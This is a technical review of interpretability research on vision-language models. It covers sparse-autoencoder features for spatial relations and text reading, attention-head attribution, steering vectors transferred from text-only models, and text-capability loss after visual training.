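Without the adapted-set requirement, intervening on the chosen features hurt performance on general questions more than on spatial ones. The features were more active on spatial questions, but the model also needed them for other questions. Choosing only adapted features avoided this damage, which suggests that the requirement helps exclude features the model uses widely.

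The difference between −1.0 and −12.3 is harder to interpret. The features that pass all the tests are a subset of those in the row above. If Batra and colleagues had chosen the features with the largest drops in both cases, the larger group could not have had the smaller effect. The averages in the last row match those of the ten top-ranked PaliGemma 2 features, so they must have chosen the features in the other row differently. Part of the apparent benefit of the neutral prompts may come from this difference in selection.

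The same problem affects Batra and colleagues' test of an SAE trained on LLaVA-MORE from a random start. The ten features they chose by odds ratio all came from layer 5 and were active on every VSR example, and removing them changed spatial accuracy by an average of only +0.2 points. Every feature that is active on all the spatial examples gets an extreme odds ratio, so the ranking could not distinguish between these features. Batra and colleagues conclude that finding spatial features requires a comparison with the base model, but the dictionary may still have contained useful spatial features that this ranking missed. Ranking both dictionaries' features by ablation effect would make the comparison fairer.

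### How much comes from the image

Besides the plain grey image, Batra and colleagues tried two other replacements for the picture while keeping the text the same. These are the changes in average activation in PaliGemma 2:

| Replacement | Spatial features | Text-reading features |
|---|---|---|
| Another picture from the test set | −7.2% | −16.6% |
| Plain grey image | −8.3% | −36.8% |
| Random pixels | −13.2% | −28.7% |

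Batra and colleagues take the reductions as confirmation that the features are grounded in the image. But the spatial features kept most of their activation under every replacement, and the activation that remained seems to come from the question or from the model's general expectations.

To judge whether a cup is left of a plate, the model has to represent both the relation in the question and the positions of the objects in the picture. If a feature represented only that the question asks about "left of", removing it would make the model worse at such questions and leave general questions unaffected. An ablation with this result therefore doesn't show that the feature represents where the objects are.

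A feature's activation could change little on average and still carry an important visual signal. For example, it might be 10 when the statement is true and 9 when it is false, with the words accounting for most of both values. Comparing the feature's activation on true and false statements about the same relation would reveal this difference. For left and right, mirroring the picture would be an even more direct test, because it reverses the answer while changing little else.

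In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how misleading interventions can be without a test of this kind. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's position, then repeated the questions with a grey image. They also trained linear classifiers to predict the correct direction from the model's internal state at the point where it answers. Chance accuracy is 50% in every column.

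| Direction | With the picture | With a grey image | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.4% | 49.4% | 84.9% |
| Above or below | 58.5% | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| In front or behind | 31.4% | 45.1% | 77.2% |

The model clearly used the picture to tell left from right. For above and below, it did equally well without the picture, mostly because it tended to answer "above". The classifier was nevertheless most accurate for above and below. For front and behind, the model did worse with the picture, which suggests that it used a real visual cue but interpreted it in reverse.

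Liao and colleagues then strengthened the internal direction for above and below. Accuracy rose by 21 points with the picture and by 19 with the grey image, so nearly all the improvement came from a stronger bias in the answers. Removing the direction reduced accuracy to chance. A direction can therefore be necessary for a model to score above chance on spatial questions even if it carries no information from the image.

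The features in LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2 may still be more than biases. Liao and colleagues studied different questions and models, and found that the models did use the image for left and right. But six of LLaVA-MORE's ten strongest features have labels such as "above", "below", "under" or "on top", the kind of relation for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not use the image. Repeating the ablations with grey images would show whether these features affect accuracy only when the image shows the objects.

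Features for reading text depend more clearly on the image. Batra and colleagues selected 1,070 of them in PaliGemma 2 by comparing questions such as "What does the sign say?" with general questions. The neutral prompts, such as "Describe this image", do not mention text, so they are a stricter test than the spatial ones. Removing each of the five top features lowered accuracy on a matching category of OCRBench, a set of text-reading tasks, by 10 to 28 points (mean 16.9). Accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.6 points. These results and the 36.8% fall in activation under a grey image make a stronger case that the features carry visual information.

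The same method also selected features linked to unsafe replies in PaliGemma 2. Removing the top feature for each of six kinds of harm lowered the success rate of attacks by 18 to 28 points. Removing a candidate feature lowered it by about 10 points on average, across 1,061 candidates.

### An earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2

Batra and colleagues tried to find out when the spatial features became important by removing the same ten directions from an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2. The table shows the change in VSR accuracy for four of the features and the mean for all ten.

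| Feature label | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Facing | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Mean of all ten | −3.2 | −12.3 |

Batra and colleagues report that the effects were about three times larger in the later checkpoint, which is correct for the average absolute change. The mean drop was almost four times larger, because two of the changes in the earlier checkpoint were improvements. The "ahead of" feature had exactly the same effect in both checkpoints.

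They conclude that PaliGemma 2 mostly acquired these features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model. The comparison cannot show this, because the earlier checkpoint was already a vision-language model. Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024) report in *PaliGemma 2* that it had been trained jointly on one billion multimodal examples, with nothing frozen, and then on 50 million more at a higher resolution. The training tasks, which Beyer and colleagues describe for the first PaliGemma, included locating objects and describing what is inside a given box. Some spatial skill could have developed during this training or come from the text-only model.

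The later checkpoint, called "mix", was trained further on a mixture of tasks. *Introducing PaliGemma 2 mix* (Sanseviero and Steiner, 2025) presents it as a version people can use directly for tasks such as answering questions and reading text. Batra and colleagues call this further training instruction tuning. Beyer and colleagues say the corresponding step for the first PaliGemma went in that direction but was not instruction tuning.

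The earlier checkpoint may also have had less accuracy to lose. Its developers intended it for further fine-tuning, not for direct use, so it may have been poor at answering true-or-false questions in the required form. Suppose it scored 55% and the later one 75%. If removing a feature reduced both to guessing, at 50%, the drops would be 5 and 25 points, even though the feature was equally essential in both. Dividing each drop by how far the checkpoint originally scored above chance would correct for this difference.

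In this comparison, removing the directions does more harm after the final training step than before it. That step might have strengthened the spatial features or taught the model to use existing spatial information in its answers.

### Which attention heads activate the features

If the spatial features contain information from the image, attention must bring it to the text positions. Both papers used attribution patching to find the attention heads that do this in LLaVA-MORE. This method quickly estimates the effect of replacing each head's output.

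The method begins by measuring how strongly a feature's direction $v_f$ is present at the text positions $T$ after the image, in the feature's layer $L$:

$$A_f = \sum_{t \in T} \left\langle x_t^{(L)}, v_f \right\rangle .$$

The model then runs once with the real image and once with every visual token replaced by the same average visual token. This average comes from 256 other examples, so the second run has typical image inputs but no information about the picture. For each head $h$, the score is

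$$s_h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left| \left\langle z_{t,h}^{\text{real}} - z_{t,h}^{\text{average}},\; \nabla_{z_{t,h}} A_f \right\rangle \right| ,$$

where $z_{t,h}$ is the head's output at position $t$. The difference shows how the picture changes the head's output, and the gradient estimates how much that change affects the feature. Two runs forward and one backward are enough to score every head at once. The researchers calculated the gradient from the real run in one version and from the averaged run in the other, and the top heads were often the same.

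A few attention heads scored much higher than the rest, and the layer scores usually peaked in the middle of the network. Heads 1 and 18 in layer 13 (L13H1 and L13H18) both ranked near the top for the features labelled "in front of" and "at the back of". On several questions about whether one thing was on top of another, L13H1 attended to the relevant parts of the picture, while the lowest-ranked heads did not.

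These heads cannot explain most of the ablation results. A head in layer 13 cannot affect earlier layers, and eight of the ten LLaVA-MORE features with published ablations are in layers 7 to 12. For the "above" feature in layer 7, whose ablation had the largest effect, the top-ranked head in both versions was L5H17. The top-ranked heads for two features can therefore differ simply because the features are in different layers.

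L13H1 may not specialize in spatial relations. Naghashyar and colleagues found that the recurring heads also attended to relevant objects and attributes when the question was not about space. These heads might retrieve information about whatever the question mentions, and later components might compare positions. The score also estimates a head's effect on the feature, not on the model's answer.

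Stronger evidence for specialised heads comes from *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), which replaced each head's activation in turn and measured the effect on the answer. Most heads in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost no effect on judgements of spatial relations. The heads that mattered were in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle to late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Attention in Space* (2026) also found fewer heads for spatial reasoning than for other functions in the vision-language models it examined.

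It is less clear whether such heads pass spatial information to the question's words or the model takes it directly from the visual tokens. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites an experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B that swapped activations between pictures and their mirror images and found that the relation reached the answer through the question's text tokens. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) also mentions this route, and cites other work in which visual tokens carried most of the spatial information. The SAEs and ablations for LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2 covered only text positions, so they cannot show which route the models use.

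Finding an object and judging its relation to another seem to depend largely on different heads. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* compared the ten most important heads for each task and found three in common in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and two in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A head that attends to the right objects, as L13H1 does, may therefore contribute little to working out which one is on top.

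## Whether features learned from text still work after visual training

The spatial features came from dictionaries that researchers had retrained on the vision-language model. Researchers can also build an SAE or a direction from a text-only model and apply it, unchanged, to a model whose backbone has since learned from images. If it still works, visual training must have kept at least part of what the old feature did.

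### Moving an SAE between versions of a model

Researchers first tried this with text alone. In 2024, a group trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and of their chat versions. They then replaced the chat model's residual stream with the reconstruction from the base model's SAE and measured how much worse the chat model became at predicting text. If $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the model's usual loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the layer's vectors set to zero, the share of the loss that the SAE recovers is

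$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

| Chat model | Normal loss | With its own SAE | With the base model's SAE | Recovered by the base model's SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 98.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 97.6% |
| Gemma-2B (first generation) | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 25.3% |

The SAEs transferred well in two models but failed in the third, Gemma. The group traced the failure to the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions, which differ far more than is usual for such pairs. A later study found that some individual features may still transfer in Gemma, even though the SAE as a whole performs badly.

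The table excludes the fewer than 1% of positions that have unusually long vectors, such as the marker at the start of a text. With those included, the base model's SAE explained only 32% of the variance in Mistral's chat version, compared with 61% without them. Training that SAE on another five million tokens raised the 32% to 65%, close to the 69% of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. A little extra training can therefore improve an old SAE's fit, but the new score doesn't measure how well the original SAE fitted.

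### A text dictionary applied to LLaVA

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues extended the test to images in a work-in-progress post on the forum LessWrong. They applied an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the first-generation Gemma-2B base model, to LLaVA-Gemma-2B. This model is built on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B, and its second training stage changed that backbone using 665,000 multimodal examples (Hinck, Olson and colleagues, 2024, *LLaVA-Gemma*). It therefore differs from the SAE's base model by two rounds of training, instruction tuning and multimodal training. In the text-only experiment, instruction tuning alone had been enough to ruin the SAE's reconstructions.

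The pictures came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Chen and colleagues ran the SAE on each picture's 576 visual tokens, combined the feature activations across the tokens, and trained a linear classifier to predict the picture's class from the result. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, with all classes weighted equally.

| Input to the classifier | Macro F1 |
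|---|---|
| SAE features of the visual tokens | 0.83 |
| LLaVA's image encoder | 0.85 |
| ResNet, a separate image network | 0.75 |
| The single token that marks the end of the image | 0.48 |

Features from layer 10 of the 18-layer backbone worked better than those from layers 6 and 17. Recording only whether a feature was active worked better than recording how strongly it was active, especially when the researchers kept few features per token.

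The score of 0.83 shows that the features retain most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but not that they kept their meaning, because the classifier learns from labelled pictures what each feature's activity implies. If a feature for recipes were active on dolphins, the classifier could use it to recognise dolphins. An SAE encoder with random weights might also preserve much of the information, since it would turn 2,048 numbers into 16,384. Chen and colleagues do not report testing one, or training a classifier on the original vectors of all the visual tokens. The end-of-image score is a poor substitute because it comes from one position instead of 576.

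The existing descriptions of the features are better evidence about meaning. At layer 0, the feature found most often in pictures of dolphins is described as responding to text about recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, the most common feature was one for underwater animals and marine research, which appeared in 88 of the 100 pictures. Layer 12 had a feature for ocean animals, which appeared in 77. The match was looser for pictures of clouds, whose two leading features at layer 12 were about divine creation and cloud computing. The cloud computing feature fits the word "cloud" better than it fits the sky, as one would expect if the model represented the picture with features it had learned from text.

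The researchers selected these examples after discarding features that occurred in more than 1,000 pictures. Features from an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma at layer 12 did not fit the examples noticeably better. For pictures of boys, one of that SAE's two leading features responds to political issues and personal beliefs.

Chen and colleagues did not measure reconstruction error, so the SAE may still have reconstructed the visual tokens poorly overall. A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), applied Gemma SAEs to PaliGemma 2 and used the features to classify CIFAR-100 images, Indian dishes and flowers. The paper reports that the approach remained effective but calls the experiment preliminary.

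### Steering with directions from the text-only model

A classifier can use a feature that the model ignores. Steering avoids this problem by adding a direction to the residual stream and recording how the model's answers change. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) computed directions in text-only models and added them to the vision-language models built on those models.

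For each type of concept, they collected 20 sentences and marked one anchor word in each. The anchor for spatial relations was "on" in "The cat is on the table", and the anchor for counting was "three" in a sentence about three apples. They ran the sentences through the text-only model and subtracted the average vector of the other words from the average vector of the anchor words:

$$m^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h^{(\ell)}(w_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h^{(\ell)}(t).$$

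Here $h^{(\ell)}(w_j)$ is the vector of anchor word $w_j$ at layer $\ell$, $K$ is 20, and $S$ contains the other tokens from the same sentences. The subtraction removes much of what the words in a sentence share. However, most spatial anchors are prepositions and most counting anchors are numerals, so the result may also contain some grammatical information.

The researchers then multiplied this vector by a strength $\alpha$ and added it at one layer of the vision-language model, to the visual tokens, the text tokens or both. To choose the layer and the strength $\alpha$, they tried 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, and kept 150 other questions for the final test. The direction therefore came only from text, but image questions determined where and how strongly to apply it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

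| Model and task | No steering | Text tokens | Visual tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, relations | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, relations | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, relations | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

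The counting results are weak because, with 150 questions, gains of 7.3 and 2.7 points are only 11 and four more correct answers. For spatial relations, most of the gain came from steering the text tokens. The old direction may have strengthened the model's representation of the relation in the question without making the visual tokens more informative.

Gan and colleagues also tried the directions on five other datasets, with the layer and strength fixed in advance. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for adding written instructions to the prompt. On What'sUp-A, which shows pairs of household objects in simple arrangements, PaliGemma2-3B improved from 62.7% to 75.4%, while Idefics3 did not. The largest gain was on CLEVR, a test of counting simple shapes in pictures, where Idefics3 improved from 59.8% to 94.0%.

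That one result accounts for nearly a third of the total gain, and it may not come entirely from better counting. Two other directions, one from SAE features and one from a linear classifier, also raised Idefics3's CLEVR score by more than 24 points. Before steering, the model had done better on Super-CLEVR, which is supposed to be harder, so something other than counting, such as the form of its answers, may have lowered its CLEVR score. Adding random directions of the same length would help test this, but Gan and colleagues report no such control. The direction for attributes such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved answers about spatial relations, so the effects are not fully specific to the concept.

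Their colour experiments are more specific. They added the "red" direction from a text-trained SAE for Gemma-2-9B to PaliGemma2-10B's visual tokens at layer 20 while the model processed an image of a yellow-orange square. As they increased the strength, the model's most probable answer changed from yellow to orange and then to red. In other tests, green turned to teal and then blue, and purple turned to pink and then red. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the right intermediate colours, so the "red" direction from text must still have a related meaning in the trained model, even at positions that hold image patches.

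### Why steering cannot show that a direction stayed put

A direction can turn a long way and still work for steering. Let $v$ be the old direction for "red" and $w$ the direction that the trained model now uses, both of length one, with a cosine of $c$ between them. Adding $\alpha v$ then amounts to

$$\alpha v = \alpha c\, w + \alpha\sqrt{1 - c^2}\; r,$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to $w$. If training turned the direction by 28 degrees, $c$ is 0.88 and the model still receives 88% of the push along $w$. Even after a turn of 60 degrees it receives half, and doubling $\alpha$ makes up for the loss. The sideways part, along $r$, may do little if no later component responds to it.

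Gan and colleagues chose the strength $\alpha$ by trial, which would compensate for such a rotation without revealing it. In PaliGemma2-3B, the best strength for spatial relations was 1.0, the largest they tried for this kind of vector. Their results are therefore compatible with the dictionary comparison for PaliGemma 2, in which most features roughly kept their old directions and some rotated.

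One could measure the turn by running the same 20 sentences through the trained backbone, computing a new vector, and comparing its direction and steering effect with the old one's. Gan and colleagues leave vectors taken directly from multimodal models to future research. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) starts with an extracted reasoning vector and trains it to fit the vision-language model's representations better, while keeping the model frozen. The angle between the vector before and after this training would give some idea of the mismatch, though training could also improve a vector that already fitted.

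### How concepts move during further training

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, measured such movement directly. They mainly studied LLaVA with a seven-billion-parameter Vicuna backbone, which they fine-tuned on captions that mention places (27,000 examples), colours (21,000) or sentiments (5,000). LLaVA had already learned to use images before this fine-tuning, so their results concern how a multimodal model becomes more specialised, not how a language model first learns to use images.

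To define concepts, they collected the residual-stream vectors for pictures whose captions contain a chosen word, such as "dog". The K-means algorithm sorted these vectors into 20 groups, and the centre of each group served as one concept. A group might contain dogs on beaches, for instance. Khayatan and colleagues then passed the same pictures through the original and the fine-tuned model. If picture $m$ has the vector $a_m$ before fine-tuning and $b_m$ after it, the shift vector for concept $k$ is the average change over the pictures $A_k$ in its group:

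$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}(b_m - a_m).$$

The shifted concept is $u_k + \alpha\Delta_k$, where $u_k$ is the original concept, $\Delta_k$ is the shift, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. The researchers grouped the fine-tuned model's vectors separately to find its own concepts, paired the two sets, and compared each shifted concept with its match.

The supplement to *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* gives figures for five concepts in a second model. One of them had a cosine of 0.63 with its fine-tuned counterpart, an angle of 51 degrees. After the shift the cosine was 0.98, or 11 degrees. Khayatan and colleagues define recovery as the improvement relative to the starting similarity, which here is

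$$\frac{0.98 - 0.63}{0.63} \approx 0.56.$$

The other four concepts began with cosines between 0.60 and 0.72 and ended between 0.90 and 0.99. Across the study's larger set of concepts, recovery ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The logit lens reads words from each concept, and most shifted concepts shared more of these words with the fine-tuned concepts than the originals did, though the match was partial.

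Part of this success follows from the definition. In K-means, the centre of a group is the average of its members, so with $\alpha = 1$

$$u_k + \Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} a_m + \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}(b_m - a_m) = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} b_m.$$

The shifted concept is the fine-tuned model's average vector for the same pictures, which is why a strength near 1 worked best. High recovery therefore means that the fine-tuned model still groups roughly the same pictures together. It is not evidence that the new concept could have been predicted from the original model, because the shift vector comes from the fine-tuned model's activations.

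Recovery was better when the pictures in a group had all moved in similar directions (correlations of 0.45 to 0.65). Some concepts only became more specialised, for example by gaining words about places. Others changed so much that they shared few words with their closest match in the fine-tuned model. In one test with the word "dog", two concepts about hot dogs moved less than the rest.

This method gives both models the same pictures, so the difference between them cannot come from new inputs, as it might in the dictionary comparisons for LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2. Researchers could apply it to initial visual training by comparing LLaVA before and after its second stage. The projector also changes in that stage, so they would need to use the same projector in both runs to isolate the effect of changes in the backbone.

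### What text-only training changes

Training on text can also move a model's features, so movement after visual training is evidence about vision only if it is larger than text training would cause. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) provides a baseline for one small model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics and refusing harmful requests, with 2,000 examples for each task, and another copy on calling software tools, with 50 examples.

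Chopra ran the same text through the model before and after visual training and compared the residual streams. He also passed both residual streams through an SAE trained on the original model, without updating the SAE, and compared the feature activations. The table shows the average cosine similarity at two of the model's 26 layers.

| Training task | Residual stream, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Residual stream, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
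|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Vectors can remain similar while their features change because much of a residual-stream vector may be the same for every input. Suppose $a$, $d$ and $e$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and training changes a vector from $10a + 2d$ to $10a + 2e$. The cosine between the old and new vectors is $100/104$, or 0.96. If the SAE's bias accounts for the constant part $10a$, only feature $d$ is active before training and only feature $e$ after it, so the feature activations have a cosine of zero.

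The drop in feature similarity partly reflects how sensitive SAEs are, since a tiny change in a vector can push a feature over its threshold. Chopra does not report how much random changes of the same size would lower the similarity. He interprets the drop as a real change in the model's representations, but it could also mean that the old dictionary no longer fits them.

He also examined which features the main directions of change switched on or off. At layer 22, features for computer code made up 40% of the 10 affected features after training on logical inference and 25% of the 20 affected features after training on mathematics, though neither task involves programming. These samples are small, but they illustrate why a feature that changes during visual training may have nothing to do with images.

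Other studies of text-only training also found selective changes. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), fine-tuning noticeably changed how far apart models place examples and counterexamples of refusal and power-seeking, but this distance changed less for stereotypes and coordination. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case in which the 20 features that shifted most included two that fine-tuning added and eight that became less active. Changing a small set of features, or even adding a few, is therefore not unique to visual training.

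### Which changes are specific to vision

The text-only results cannot be used as a baseline to subtract from the vision-language results, because the studies measured different things. Chopra measured which features of a fixed dictionary were active, while Naghashyar and colleagues retrained the dictionary and measured how far its directions had turned. The studies also used different models, amounts of training and test inputs.

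The dictionary comparisons lacked a control, and a fairer comparison would add one by training a second copy of the base model without images. This copy would learn from the same questions and answers as the copy trained on pictures, but with a detailed written description in place of each picture. Researchers could then give both copies the same plain text and compare them with the base model. Features that changed only in the copy trained on pictures might have changed because of the pictures. Researchers would also have to check how much each copy had changed overall, since a copy that simply learned more would have more changed features.

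Visual training may change features at different depths than text-only training does. In Chopra's experiments, features changed most at layer 22, the deepest of the three layers he examined, and in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, the differences were concentrated in the last three layers. By contrast, most of LLaVA-MORE's adapted features are in the middle layers, near where image content reaches the question in other LLaVA models. However, features counted as adapted only if they were active on inputs with images, and this requirement alone could favour the middle layers.

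## What visual training does to the model's handling of plain text

When only the projector has been trained, a vision-language model answers a plain text question exactly as its base model would, because text does not pass through the projector. Training the backbone on images can change those answers. Researchers measure any change by giving the same text questions to the vision-language model and to the text-only model it was built from. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA did consistently worse than its backbone, Vicuna, on text-only exam and science questions.

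### Losses in the models of 2024

*Wings* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) named the problem text-only forgetting. They trained vision-language models from two backbones on the same data and compared each with its backbone on 16 sets of text questions. With Qwen1.5-7B as the backbone and SigLIP as the image encoder, scores fell on 12 of the 16. The table gives four of the scores, along with the matching scores for Wings, the team's own design.

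| Test | Qwen1.5-7B | After visual training | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 60.9 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| RACE-High, reading comprehension | 71.1 | 57.7 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 56.8 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| SIQA, social situations | 45.6 | 51.7 | 49.6 |

The drop in text scores depended on the backbone. With the same encoder, Vicuna lost only half a point on MMLU but six points on RACE-High. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the improved scores to the fine-tuning data, which included more varied language and material similar to the tests.

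They also looked for a sign of forgetting in the attention weights. For inputs with an image in the middle, they added up the attention that each layer pays to the text before the image and to the text after it. This gives two curves across the layers, and the attention shift measures how poorly they correlate:

$$\text{shift} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\rho\left(\text{attention}_{\text{before}},\ \text{attention}_{\text{after}}\right)\right].$$

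The shift is 0 if the curves rise and fall together and 2 if they move in opposite directions. Across more than 100 models, those with a larger shift tended to do worse on text. This does not show that the shift causes forgetting. The researchers measured the shift on inputs with images, whereas forgetting appears on text-only inputs, so a large overall change to the backbone could cause both.

At NVIDIA, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *NVLM*, compared larger models with their backbones. In each pair below, the backbone's score comes first.

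| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 82.3 / 80.6 | 91.1 / 89.9 | 59.7 / 49.2 | 86.0 / 74.4 |
| InternVL2 76B | 82.0 / 78.5 | 93.0 / 87.1 | 51.0 / 42.5 | 81.7 / 71.3 |
| NVLM-D 72B | 82.3 / 82.0 | 91.1 / 92.9 | 59.7 / 73.1 | 86.0 / 88.4 |

The two older models lost the most on harder mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval). NVLM-D and LLaVA-OneVision are both built on Qwen2-72B-Instruct, but NVLM-D's average rose by 4.3 points. About three quarters of that gain came from MATH. NVLM's training data included many mathematics problems with images, as well as text-only mathematics and code problems whose answers GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had refined. The gain may have little to do with images, but Dai and colleagues did not train a version on the text alone, which would have tested this.

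### Newer models and their text-only counterparts

By 2025, developers were reporting that their vision-language models roughly matched text-only ones on plain text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares Qwen3-VL with text-only Qwen3 models. The fairest comparison is with the 2507 release, because the original Qwen3 had older post-training, the instruction and reinforcement training that follows pretraining. Newer post-training can raise scores a lot without any images. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the text-only 4B model scored 41.7% in the original release and 62.0% in the 2507 release.

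These are the scores for the versions that answer without extended reasoning, with the text-only 2507 model first in each pair:

| Test | 4B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 69.6 / 67.1 | 78.4 / 77.8 | 83.0 / 81.8 |
| GPQA, science | 62.0 / 55.9 | 70.4 / 70.4 | 77.5 / 74.3 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 47.4 / 46.6 | 61.3 / 69.3 | 70.3 / 74.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 35.1 / 37.9 | 43.2 / 42.6 | 51.8 / 54.3 |
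| IFEval, exact instructions | 83.4 / 82.3 | 84.7 / 85.8 | 88.7 / 87.8 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests | 43.4 / 30.4 | 69.0 / 58.5 | 79.2 / 77.4 |

The gaps are mostly small, except for the smaller models' losses on Arena-Hard. In this pairing, the 235B model scored higher than its text-only counterpart on 5 of 17 tests, and the version with extended reasoning scored higher on 3 of 22, although Qwen's developers write that the 235B model does better on most language benchmarks.

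*InternVL3* (2025) likewise reports that its models beat the Qwen2.5 chat models on most text benchmarks. Both sets of models started from the same pretrained models but had different post-training, so the result compares two training programmes rather than the same model before and after visual training.

Independent tests gave less favourable results. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, extracted the language backbones of six released models and ran them on text alone. All six did worse than their text-only reference models on IFEval, which checks by rule whether an answer obeys instructions about things like length or exact phrases. Each percentage below is the share of the 541 prompts that a model passed.

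| Vision-language model | Reference model | Reference score | Score after visual training | Prompts lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 81.3 | 43 / 33 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 77.8 | 56 / 27 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.4 | 43.4 | 83 / 40 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.1 | 63.2 | 96 / 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.1 | 62.5 | 91 / 39 |
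| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 81.9 | 63.2 | 126 / 25 |

Qwen's own report gives 83.0% for Qwen3-8B on this test, almost the same as Choi and colleagues found, but 83.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The two sources disagree about whether visual training lowered the score. The two evaluations may have used different prompts or sampling settings, which can affect scores a lot on a test that checks exact wording.

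To test whether any further training would do similar damage, Choi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL with a version of the same reference model that had received more training on text only. On IFEval, the text-only version did not change, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 9.6 points. On GSM8K, the text-only version gained 5.5 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3. Both declined on GPQA, the text-only version by 4.0 points and Qwen2.5-VL by 9.8. The two models differ in more than whether they were trained on images, but the researchers also ran a matched comparison from a shared starting model, which likewise suggested that visual training caused the damage.

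Choi and colleagues trace the losses on plain text to attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. In language models, much of it goes to an early position, called the sink. Visual training changes the weights that compute queries and keys, which can weaken the sink. Choi and colleagues suggest that attention then spreads over uninformative positions and the model keeps track of exact wording less reliably.

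They measured how strong the sink was before visual training. If $a$ is the share of attention that goes to the sink, then

$$S = \operatorname{median}\,\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Qwen3-8B has an $S$ of 2.36 (91% of attention), while Olmo-3 has 0.24 (56%). Across the six pairs, the rank correlation between $S$ and the change on IFEval was 0.97. Those pairs include only four reference models, but the correlation was still 0.88 across a set of 17 pairs. As with the attention shift in Wings, the correlation doesn't prove causation. Qwen3 rescales the queries and keys in each attention head, which could explain why its sink survives, but adding this rescaling to another model after its text training did not protect that model's sink.

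These comparisons do not show whether a model still refuses harmful text requests after visual training. The text benchmarks in *Wings*, *NVLM* and the Qwen3-VL report do not measure refusal. The Qwen3-VL report includes "alignment tasks", but these test writing and instruction following.

### How the remedies work

The most common remedy is to mix text-only examples into the visual training. Weight changes that help with images but harm text then raise the loss on the text examples, so training counteracts them. Including text-only data isn't enough by itself, since LLaVA-OneVision's training also included some. Dai and colleagues attribute their better result to the quality of their text-only data. InternVL3's developers used about 25% text-only data, and Qwen3-VL's used roughly equal numbers of text-only and image examples to prepare the model for extended reasoning.

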